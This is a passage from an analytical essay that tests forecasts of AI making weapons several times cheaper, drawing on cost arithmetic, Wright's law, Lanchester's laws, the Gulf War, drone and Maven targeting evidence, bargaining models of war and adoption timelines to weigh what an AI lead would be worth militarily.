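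Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, because they need more paperwork than commercial ones and their makers have to hire people with security clearances, who are scarce and expensive. A government would have to clear an AI system only once and could then run as many copies as it liked. Pimpale also cites an index that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. This is weak support, because the index measures how far AI's abilities overlap with an industry's work, not how much cheaper its products would become.

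### Adding up the savings

At the midpoint of each range, research accounts for 38 per cent of total cost, administration for 21 per cent and cost of revenues for 41 per cent. Suppose AI cuts research and administration costs by 90 per cent, and cost of revenues by a third, since much of that work is physical. The new cost is 0.38 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.67, or about 0.33 of the old one, a threefold reduction. The same savings would reduce costs by a factor of 2.6 for the company with the highest production costs and 3.6 for the other company.

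To make the product ten times cheaper, cost of revenues would also have to fall by 90 per cent. Even if research and administration became free, it would have to fall by 76 per cent. Either reduction would be hard to achieve, because cost of revenues includes welding, assembly and metal, and the forecast leaves out robots.

Pimpale answers that bought-in parts will get cheaper too, because their makers also spend heavily on desk work. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and qualification testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales.

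This is a good reply, and the formula can account for it. Suppose parts make up half of cost of revenues and fall in price by the same factor as the finished product. If x is the new cost as a fraction of the old, then x = 0.059 + 0.205x + 0.137, where the last term is the cost of in-house production work. Solving this gives x = 0.25, so the product becomes about four times cheaper. If parts make up four fifths of cost of revenues, it becomes nearly six times cheaper. It becomes ten times cheaper only if parts make up all of cost of revenues for every supplier in the chain, which would mean that no supplier pays for manual work or raw materials.

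The star tracker also shows that AI isn't the only way to get these savings. Suppose the components cost $5,000 and the other $95,000 is each unit's share of one-off development and testing. If AI cuts that share by 90 per cent, the price falls to $14,500. A country that is behind in AI could reach the same price without it by ordering ten times as many star trackers.

Both launch companies have also been developing bigger rockets, so much of the research spending in their accounts is for future products and is a poor guide to the cost of the rockets they sell now. For a missile that has been in production for years, manufacturing will make up a larger share of the cost. With a hypothetical split of 10, 10 and 80 per cent, the original savings would make the missile only 1.8 times cheaper.

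| Shares: research, administration, cost of revenues | Saved on each | Parts within cost of revenues that fall in price with the product | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 80 | 90%, 90%, a third | None | 1.8 |
| 38, 21, 41 | 90%, 90%, a third | None | 3.0 |
| 38, 21, 41 | 100%, 100%, a third | None | 3.7 |
| 38, 21, 41 | 90%, 90%, a third of in-house work | Half | 4.1 |
| 38, 21, 41 | 90%, 90%, a third of in-house work | Four fifths | 5.9 |
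| 38, 21, 41 | 90%, 90%, 90% | None | 10 |

Without better robots, Pimpale's evidence seems to support a threefold to sixfold cut in cost better than a tenfold one, and a smaller cut for weapons already in mass production. A tenfold cut is most believable for products like specialised satellites, which companies design at great expense and build in small numbers. Even a threefold cut would be very large by the standards of the arms industry, and it could matter a good deal in contests that depend on relative cost, such as the one between missiles and interceptors.

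### Two lessons from aircraft

Arms makers have achieved tenfold savings before, at least in labour. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is now called Wright's law. If the first aircraft takes h hours of labour, the nth takes h × n^−0.32.

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan built about 8,700 B-24 bombers during the Second World War, including those it shipped as kits. That is about 13 doublings of cumulative output, so by Wright's law the last bomber needed about 5 per cent as much labour as the first, and labour would have fallen tenfold by roughly the 1,200th. The price of a bomber fell less than this because it also included materials and engines. Practice was also not the only cause of the savings. Wartime factories were getting better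 tools and much larger orders, and Wright's law does not separate these effects from those of practice.

Modern weapons rarely get far down this curve, because governments buy so few. The Navy's new hypersonic missile, Conventional Prompt Strike, is an extreme case. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven a year against a target of 12, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit reported by DefenseScoop (2026). Even at the target rate, building 1,200 missiles would take a century. AI could be more useful for such weapons than in a wartime bomber plant, because savings on design don't depend on building thousands of copies. The GAO also blamed some of the delays on missing and unclear work standards, which better documentation might fix.

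Combat aircraft, however, have become much more expensive since the Second World War. A P-51 Mustang fighter cost about $51,000 in 1945, or roughly $900,000 in today's money. An F-35A costs around $80 million, some ninety times as much, an increase of nearly 6 per cent a year above inflation. In the 1980s the aerospace executive Norman Augustine joked that if the trend continued, the entire American defence budget would buy only one aircraft in 2054.

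Aircraft designers got computers, simulation software and automated machine tools during those decades, and fighters still became more expensive. The F-35 is a far better aircraft than the Mustang because air forces spent the productivity gains, and much more, on stealth, sensors and speed. The cost-share formula assumes that customers keep buying the same design, but they may prefer to spend AI's savings on a better one. Cost control has also been poor. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's most expensive programmes have consistently exceeded their cost estimates since 1990.

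Some buyers are now turning to cheaper weapons. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Pentagon plan to mix expensive missiles with cheap ones that will arrive faster and in larger numbers. Stone's *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts* (2026) reports that new arms companies are using car chips and pipes made for oil and gas drilling. These savings come from ordinary commercial parts, so a rival without advanced AI could copy them.

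### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens if robots do improve. The paper, which they call a rough research note, comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after AI starts speeding up its own development, and to go more slowly than that process, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

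In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone and get instant advice, while AI reorganises the factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs, which gives twelve, then round down.

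The last factor shouldn't count towards cheaper weapons, since doubling the number of workers doubles both output and total pay. The other two may overlap, because good workers are part of what makes a firm productive. Still, this stage could supply much of what Pimpale's argument lacks. If production became six times as efficient and the entire cost of revenues fell by the same factor, the product in the earlier example would be nearly eight times cheaper, still without new robots.

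In the second stage, robots and other machines take over physical work entirely, including the work of making more machines. What matters then is the doubling time. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's hardware and plenty of AI to run it, the initial doubling time would be about a year, and they get there in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year. If all of that output went into new factories, the stock would double in two years, and better management by AI might halve this.
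- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. Working day and night at the pace of a very good employee, it could do the work of six people who earn $40,000 each, so it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories for the robots stretches this to between one and two years, and cheaper engineering brings it back to about a year.

Both methods assume robots that can do any manual job, but nobody can buy such robots yet. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites Stanford research which found that AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. Davidson and Hadshar are also inconsistent about their result, because the appendix that derives it concludes that doubling would take "a few years".

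The difference matters because growth speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. Based on learning curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double one to five times before the doubling time halves. Suppose it takes three doublings, about the same as in Wright's law. If the first three take a year each, there are eight times as many robots after three years and 64 times as many after four and a half. If they take three years each, the eightfold increase takes nine years.

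The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building because small things are quicker to make. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are poor evidence about when factories might reach them. The first two stages are more useful for defence planning for the 2030s.

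Davidson and Hadshar don't expect shortages of raw materials to stop growth, because past economies have generally found substitutes. But they acknowledge that a single type of equipment whose cost falls slowly could hold back everything else. Missile factories already have similar problems.

### Where production gets stuck

A missile production line can stop for lack of an item that makes up a tiny share of the missile's cost. Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026) reports that ammonium perchlorate, a main ingredient of solid rocket fuel, has only one American producer. The number of American companies making solid rocket motors fell from six to two between 1995 and 2017, and both depend on many of the same small suppliers. In October 2025 an explosion at one of these suppliers, a Tennessee explosives plant, killed 16 people. The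 cost-share formula doesn't account for such risks, so an analyst has to check separately which inputs a factory can't do without.

Changing supplier takes time because propellant is sensitive to small changes in its ingredients. A typical propellant has 10 to 12 ingredients, and Andy Davis of the rocket-motor company Nammo told Breaking Defense that even a new brand of aluminium powder means redeveloping the recipe. The company then has to requalify the propellant, and perhaps the motor and the missile too. AI might find a new recipe in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to mix it and fire test motors. Pimpale accepts this limit in the longer essay and calls it an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project finishes only twice as fast.

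Minerals are a problem that better engineering can't quickly solve. China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and has tightened its export controls on rare earths since 2025. Vision of Humanity reports that more than 80,000 components in American weapons depend on minerals that China controls. Chinese factories also installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States. If AI makes design cheap, manufacturing will be a larger share of the remaining cost. In the example where the product costs a third as much, cost of revenues rises from 41 to 82 per cent of the total. If China and the United States both had good AI, the one with better factories would have the advantage.

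The supply of skilled workers is another limit, and several companies are trying to need fewer of them. In March 2026 the manufacturer Hadrian opened a highly automated, 2.2-million-square-foot plant in Alabama to make submarine parts, according to the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026). With its software and robots, experienced workers don't have to manage every step. But Manufacturing Today's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to scale US defense manufacturing* says it takes 18 to 24 months to go from the start of the project to full production, since the company still has to train people, validate its processes and satisfy the customer. The arms company Anduril was also still filling its new Ohio factory that month. Cushman's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production* shows a production line for its Fury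 drone with plenty of empty floor beside it.

Procurement rules affect both speed and price. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, so the company has little reason to cut costs. A document published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that established companies even prefer designs that are hard to produce, because these keep competitors out. Under a fixed-price contract, the company has a reason to use AI to cut costs, but may keep the savings as profit until the government negotiates a new price.

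The largest American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The Pentagon has a faster route meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. AI could help that technology mature sooner, but it would do less about a policy that lets programmes start before they are ready.

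### What output and productivity looked like in 2026

The war with Iran tested how fast American factories could respond to urgent demand. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in a 39-day campaign, after buying an average of 86 a year for a decade. Park concludes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the problem is now time rather than money, and estimates that the stock will not recover until late 2030.

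In Park's timetable for another cruise missile, the JASSM, the Pentagon needs about six months to sign a contract once the budget year begins, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the order takes another 11 months. If AI did all the contract work instantly, the total would fall from about 53 months to 47. To save much more time, AI would have to speed up the suppliers and the factory.

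Ordinary investment can still increase weapons production substantially. Park reports plans to raise annual capacity from 96 to 400 for THAAD interceptors and from about 650 to 2,000 for the latest Patriot interceptors. Breaking Defense reports that one supplier of motor cases increased its monthly output elevenfold after the rocket-motor maker L3Harris paid for new tooling. None of these increases required a breakthrough in AI, and a rival with money and factories could achieve the same, so they are a useful baseline.

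Figures for the whole economy show modest gains. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave the first estimates of growth in the quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent for business as a whole but 0.3 per cent for manufacturing. In December the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the yearly gain for business up to 2.4 per cent and put manufacturing productivity 0.1 per cent below its level a year before. Manufacturing productivity has grown by just 0.3 per cent a year since late 2019.

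For weapons to become ten times cheaper by 2035, their cost would have to fall by about 23 per cent every year from 2026. The factory statistics show no sign that such a fall has begun. This is only weak evidence against Pimpale's forecast, because arms makers are a small part of manufacturing and the forecast depends on AI that can do far more engineering than today's. A better early sign would be the price of a missile that the Pentagon buys every year. If that price fell quickly after adjusting for inflation, with no change in the design or the size of the order, AI might be making weapons cheaper.

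## From better or cheaper weapons to fighting power

If AI cut the price of weapons to a third, which is about the low end of what Pimpale's evidence supports, a state could buy three times as many for the same money. Depending on how the two sides fight, this could make its armed forces anywhere from slightly stronger to nine times as strong. Even a much stronger force can fail to achieve its government's aims.

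### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised equations for how quickly two forces destroy each other. Suppose a Red force has A units and a Blue force has B. Each Red unit can destroy Blue units at a rate α, and each Blue unit can destroy Red units at a rate β.

Lanchester's square law describes aimed fire. The Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that studies historical battles, explains that it applies when both sides know where their opponents are and can switch to a new target after each kill. It also assumes that every unit is in range and that losses build up gradually. Red's losses then depend only on how many Blue units are shooting, and Blue's only on how many Red units are:

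dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. Red therefore wins a fight to the finish if αA² is larger than βB² at the start. The number of units is squared because an extra unit adds to its own side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

The linear law describes fire by troops who know only roughly where the enemy is. A larger force in the same area is easier to hit by chance, so each side's losses depend on the size of both forces:

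dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Now αA − βB stays constant, and each side's fighting strength is proportional to its numbers. The linear law also fits hand-to-hand combat in which each soldier can fight only one enemy at a time.

Suppose Red and Blue have equal budgets and Blue can buy 100 tanks. Red's tanks are just as good but cost a third as much, so Red has 300. Under the linear law, Red is three times as strong and loses 100 tanks in destroying Blue's 100. Under the square law, it is nine times as strong and loses only about 17. If Red instead used AI to make its tanks three times as deadly at the old price, it would be three times as strong under either law. So if the square law holds, cutting the cost of a tank to a third adds more strength than tripling its deadliness.

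| What Red's budget buys, against 100 Blue units | Strength relative to Blue: linear law | Strength relative to Blue: square law | Red's losses: linear law | Red's losses: square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 equal units | 3 | 9 | 100 | 17 |
| 100 units, each three times as deadly | 3 | 3 | 33 | 18 |
| 129 equal units | 1.3 | 1.7 | 100 | 48 |

The last row includes the cost of crews, fuel, training and repairs. If equipment makes up a third of a tank unit's lifetime cost, and the equipment's price falls to a third, the unit still costs seven ninths as much as before, so the same budget buys only 29 per cent more units. Cheap weapons add much more when they need few operators, which is one reason for the interest in drones.

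Better sensors could also move a force from the linear law to the square law. Artillery that shells a wood because enemy infantry is somewhere inside follows the linear law. If drones and software show the gunners where each squad is, they can aim their fire, and numbers matter more.

### Why real battles fit neither law

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, compared the linear, square and logarithmic laws with detailed daily data from two large battles of the Second World War. None fitted particularly well. With the right coefficients, all three gave about the same result, so a decent fit is poor evidence for any of them. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), which used data from the whole campaign and added air sorties, rejected both the linear and the square law. In *lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016),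 the Dupuy Institute counts nine tests on data it had developed, and says that none could establish the square law or, really, the linear one. A 1954 analysis of Iwo Jima supported the square law, but the forces on that small island were unusually concentrated.

One reason for the poor fit is that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, and at any moment much of each army isn't in contact with the enemy. An analysis of Kursk got considerably better results by counting only the forces actively fighting. The rates α and β also change during a battle, as troops dig in, tire or run short of ammunition. Lucas and Turkes found that no version with constant rates fitted very well. Also, most armies retreat or surrender before they are destroyed.

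Superior numbers alone don't decide battles either. The Dupuy Institute describes two sets of historical battles in which the ratio of forces poorly predicted who won. Some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power 1.5, which would turn a threefold advantage in numbers into about a fivefold advantage in fighting power. But the laws are more useful for showing how much an answer depends on its assumptions than for predicting the outcome of a war.

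### Production in the world wars

Numerical advantages predict the outcomes of long wars better than those of single battles. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that "productive balances" have usually decided long wars between coalitions of great powers. In 1913 Britain, France and Russia made about 28 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, and Germany and Austria-Hungary about 19 per cent. Despite that advantage, the Allies had not beaten Germany after three years of war. In 1917 the United States joined them and Russia dropped out, which raised the Allied share to about 52 per cent, and Germany asked for an armistice the next year.

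According to Kennedy's figures, the Allies produced $62.5 billion of armaments in 1943 and the Axis $18.3 billion, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. A state with the same budget as its rival would have a similar advantage if its weapons cost a third as much. The Allies' production advantage was decisive only because they had time to use it. They took about two more years to win and suffered huge losses.

Shorter wars fit this pattern less well. Britain and France had resources comparable to Germany's in 1940, but France fell in six weeks. In 1870 Prussia beat a France whose economy was about as large as its own. Kennedy attributes this to Prussia and its German allies having more railways, better arranged for war, and two and a half times as much coal. That may be right, but it means an analyst has to know before the war starts which kinds of production will matter.

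Efficiency seems to matter as well as total output. Ding and Dafoe cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. Beckley argues that they turned their resources into better weapons and military organisation. A state that raises its productivity with AI might gain the same advantage, but productive countries also tend to have well-educated soldiers and competent officials, and automating factories wouldn't necessarily provide either.

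### Technology and skill in the 1991 Gulf War

The Gulf War is the usual example of what better technology can do. In less than six weeks, a US-led coalition defeated an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 of its 795,000 troops. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts that loss rate at less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was also a famously one-sided victory. Every published forecast of the coalition's casualties was too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

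In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as a model for an AI lead. He thinks the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He imagines AI compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal pace. At ten times, a one-year lead would put a state nine years of progress ahead of a rival still moving at the normal pace, and a three-year lead would put it 27 years ahead. Only the three-year lead would match the coalition's, unless AI sped up research even more.

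Biddle, a political scientist, doubts that technology alone explains the war's outcome. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back. The U.S. Marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's thermal sights or newest armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern M1A1 tanks had almost always lost to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated Soviet-built T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had.

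In Biddle's view, coalition technology was so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes it could exploit. At the battle of 73 Easting, an Iraqi brigade had piled loose sand around its vehicles instead of digging them in. The piles showed American gunners where to aim and did not stop their shells. The Iraqi lookouts sent no warning. After weeks of air attack, many crews were sheltering away from their vehicles, and some mistook the first explosions for another bombing raid. One American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

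The Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, built a computer model of this battle and ran it under different conditions. Biddle used the results to separate the effects of technology from those of skill.

| Conditions in the simulation | U.S. vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle, with poor Iraqi positions and no warning | 2 |
| Iraqis have warning but poor positions | About 2 |
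| Iraqis have good positions but no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis have good positions and warning | Almost 50 |
| No U.S. thermal sights; Iraqis make both errors | 16 |
| No U.S. thermal sights; Iraqis have warning but poor positions | 39 |
| No U.S. thermal sights or air supremacy; Iraqis make both errors | 40 |
| Full U.S. technology but a strung-out attack; Iraqis make both errors | More than 25 |

Against the full American technology, the Iraqis gained almost nothing by correcting only one error, but when they corrected both, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles. Biddle concludes that modern weapons widen the gap in fighting power between skilled and unskilled armies, but have much less effect on wars between equally skilled ones.

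*Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997) answers several analysts who disagreed. By Biddle's account, Daryl Press argued that superior technology and superior skill were each enough for a one-sided victory. Press's example for skill was Burqan, where poorly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and his example for technology was Wadi Al Batin, where American M1 tanks won easily even at short range. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is easier than attacking, and that the Iraqis at Wadi Al Batin were very bad shots. At least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits between them at point-blank range, but still destroyed four M1s.

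The critics disagreed with one another. Thomas Keaney emphasised air power, which Press, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, later called "neither sufficient nor necessary" for defeating Iraq. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's better awareness of what was happening on the battlefield. They also objected that Biddle's theory rested almost entirely on a simulation of one brief battle. Biddle answered, correctly, that the simulation was one of several kinds of evidence. Of the others, the training-centre results are the most convincing. But the losses in the table depend on how well the simulation represented the battle, so their general pattern is more believable than the exact figures.

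Press and Biddle were also explaining different things, Press why the coalition won so clearly and Biddle why it lost so few people. Press's answer could be enough for a government that wonders whether AI would let it defeat a weak state. A government that is counting on beating a competent rival with few losses needs Biddle's answer, which gives less reason for confidence.

Biddle also suspects that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had had American equipment but used it as badly as their own. This complicates Aschenbrenner's analogy, because 27 years of extra progress might not produce a victory as one-sided as the Gulf War against a well-trained army. AI could also provide some of the skill that a poorly trained army lacks. A program that prompted a unit to dig in, and raised the alarm when a lookout failed to report, might have corrected both errors in the simulation.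 A country wouldn't need the world's best AI for that, so cheap, ordinary systems could reduce the leader's advantage.

### Drones and AI targeting in recent wars

The war in Ukraine has tested cheap weapons on a larger scale than any other recent war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. But they also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video, never reached their targets.

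Radio jamming is a major cause of these failures, because it cuts the link between pilot and drone. Software can help by locking on to the target and steering the last part of the flight without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that drones with such autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, up from 10 to 20 per cent. That would be a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement, or about 2- to 4-fold compared with Watling and Reynolds's estimate that 20 to 40 per cent got through.

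Neither comparison is a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for easier or more valuable targets. But even the smaller gain would be useful. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 20 per cent of the time, so that each hit costs $2,500. If $200 of extra equipment raises the hit rate to 70 per cent, each hit costs $1,000. That is a large saving from a narrow use of AI, but it lasts only until the enemy finds a way to counter it.

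Larger numbers of drones haven't given either side a quick victory. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, three times as many drones as it bought in 2024. Russia was also expanding its drone forces, and both sides learned to spread out, hide and jam drones. Neither of Lanchester's laws accounts for this kind of adaptation.

The war with Iran tested AI in headquarters rather than in weapons. The United States used the Maven Smart System, software powered by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose and assign targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. That is an average of roughly 400 a day after the first day.

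It is unclear how many of these strikes were due to AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats the Washington Post's more careful claim that AI was part of the reason for the first day's total. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that AI can speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. To measure AI's effect, an analyst would need a similar campaign without Maven, and would have to separate the software's contribution from that of the aircraft, missiles and months of planning. The supply of munitions was also a limit, since the campaign used Tomahawks far faster than factories could replace them.

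Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also said that the AI systems had largely done what they were designed to do. Maven could help staff find the next target but couldn't predict for the president whether destroying it would make Iran give in.

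The evidence on accuracy is also discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) examines early American use of Maven in Somalia and finds that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the pace and rules of the air campaign also affect civilian harm. A deadly strike on an Iranian school in 2026 raised similar doubts about the Pentagon's plans for AI targeting (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Besides harming civilians, targeting errors can widen a war.

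NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 and said the purchase had taken only six months, one of the fastest in its history. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon official in September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel used the American system. These claims are about how quickly the software has spread and don't measure how much better anyone fights with it.

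### More power without better results

The result in Iran fits the argument of *The More Dismal Science* (2024) by Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech. Lindsay writes that "Military power is not a simple production function", meaning that a state can't predict how much adding data, chips and algorithms will help it win. The United States had far more advanced forces than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it failed to win any of those wars decisively.

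To show why, Lindsay assumes for the sake of argument that better AI makes armies fight better. He then uses the bargaining model of war, in which two states can either divide something they both want or fight over it. Because both sides lose something by fighting, some division leaves both better off than a war would, provided they agree about who would win.

Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 100, each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war, and the side with better AI has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI leader between 40 and 60. If AI raises the leader's chance of winning to 80 per cent, the range becomes 70 to 90, and the leader can expect a much better deal without fighting.

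But this works only if the rival knows about the change. If the AI advantage depends on secrecy or surprise, the leader can't reveal it without helping the rival counter it. A rival that still believes the odds are even will offer at most 60, while the leader will accept no less than 70. The two then go to war, although both would have preferred a deal if they had known the same facts.

AI can also make war cheaper. If each side's cost falls from 10 to 2, the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 78 and 82, and small misjudgements become more likely to lead to war. Lindsay adds that a state that sends robots may look unwilling to risk its own people. The target may then doubt that state's resolve and attack civilians instead of the robots. He cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

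Lindsay expects human judgement to remain necessary. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgement more valuable. Military organisations tend to become more complicated as a result, and AI may make them harder to coordinate in the confusion of battle.

Lindsay's argument shows that a gain in military power could affect politics in several ways, but it doesn't show that the effects would be small. The argument is also weaker when the lead is very large and visible, because there is less to misjudge if everyone can see that one state would win quickly and lose almost nobody. Even so, Iran kept fighting the United States, which was vastly stronger.

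### How long armed forces take to adopt AI

Armed forces have to learn to use a weapon before it adds to their fighting power. Ding and Dafoe think this will take longer with AI than most people expect, because electricity also took longer than expected. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and replace guns. Instead, armed forces got searchlights, telephones, radio and better ways to aim and fire naval guns. Each was useful, but the benefits spread across many parts of the armed forces over several decades.

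Radio shows why militaries can take so long to make full use of a new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio sets by 1900. The U.S. Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Germany didn't equip its whole air force with radio until 1938.

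Ding and Dafoe also use electricity to test which countries gain most. Before the First World War, Russia's military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised electrical firms, but it had little domestic electrical industry to draw on. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. Its soldiers did not know how to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans won the battle and captured about 100,000 men. Britain had a much stronger civilian electrical industry and made far better use of the technology.

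Russia's general poverty might also explain the difference. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and find that Russia came much closer to matching Britain in them. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only two countries and one general-purpose technology, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects may not come until around the 2050s. But they note evidence that general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity as history has gone on.

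AI might further shorten the time adoption takes by doing some of the work. An AI agent can write the software that connects an old radar to a new command system and teach a soldier to use both, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign a factory. Maven has already spread quickly, from more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to the head of the American agency that ran much of the programme, to about five times as many by September 2026. In Ding and Dafoe's view, however, buying a technology isn't enough to adopt it, so judging Maven's adoption also requires knowing what its users do differently.

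A rough calculation shows how much agents might speed up adoption. On Ding and Dafoe's timetable, about 27 years of adoption remain. Suppose a third of that time goes on technical work, a third on training, and a third on reorganising units and persuading officers to give up old habits. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster and the training twice as fast, but doesn't speed up reorganisation, adoption takes about 14 more years and the full effects arrive around 2040. If reorganisation also takes half as long, they arrive around 2036.

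The equal split is a guess, but the part that AI speeds up least will make up most of the remaining delay. War can speed up that part, because commanders who keep using old methods lose battles and are sometimes replaced. A country with the best AI could therefore take longer to adopt it in peacetime than a less advanced country that is fighting for its survival.

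## How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

A lead in AI gives a country some time before its rival can do the same things, and that time is worth more the faster the leader is growing. A one-year lead means 3 per cent more output than the follower if the leader's economy grows by 3 per cent a year, and twice as much output if it doubles every year.

### The lead-time formula

Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L years later, and output doubles every D years. The leader is then always L/D doublings ahead, so:

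leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(L/D)

| Lead time | Doubling time | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 20 years | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 12 years | 1.06 times |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 times |
| 2 years | 6 months | 16 times |

The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years. A 20-year doubling time means growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. The 12-year doubling time comes from a RAND growth model, which suggests that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to ordinary growth of 2 per cent, for a total of 5.8 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one year for an early industrial explosion.

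If both countries spend the same share of their output on equally good weapons, Lanchester's laws imply that the leader has 15 to 32 per cent more fighting strength than its rival in the first row, and 16 to 256 times as much in the last.

When growth is speeding up, the exponent is the number of doublings the leader has completed in the last L years. The gap in output can therefore widen even if the follower stays the same number of years behind. With a one-year lead, the leader is 9 per cent ahead when output doubles every eight years and 41 per cent ahead when it doubles every two. When output doubles every six months, the leader produces four times as much as the follower.

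### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to the whole world in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He thinks a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing faster than the others, without attacking anyone. He doesn't address whether its rivals would attack first, and his conclusions are tentative.

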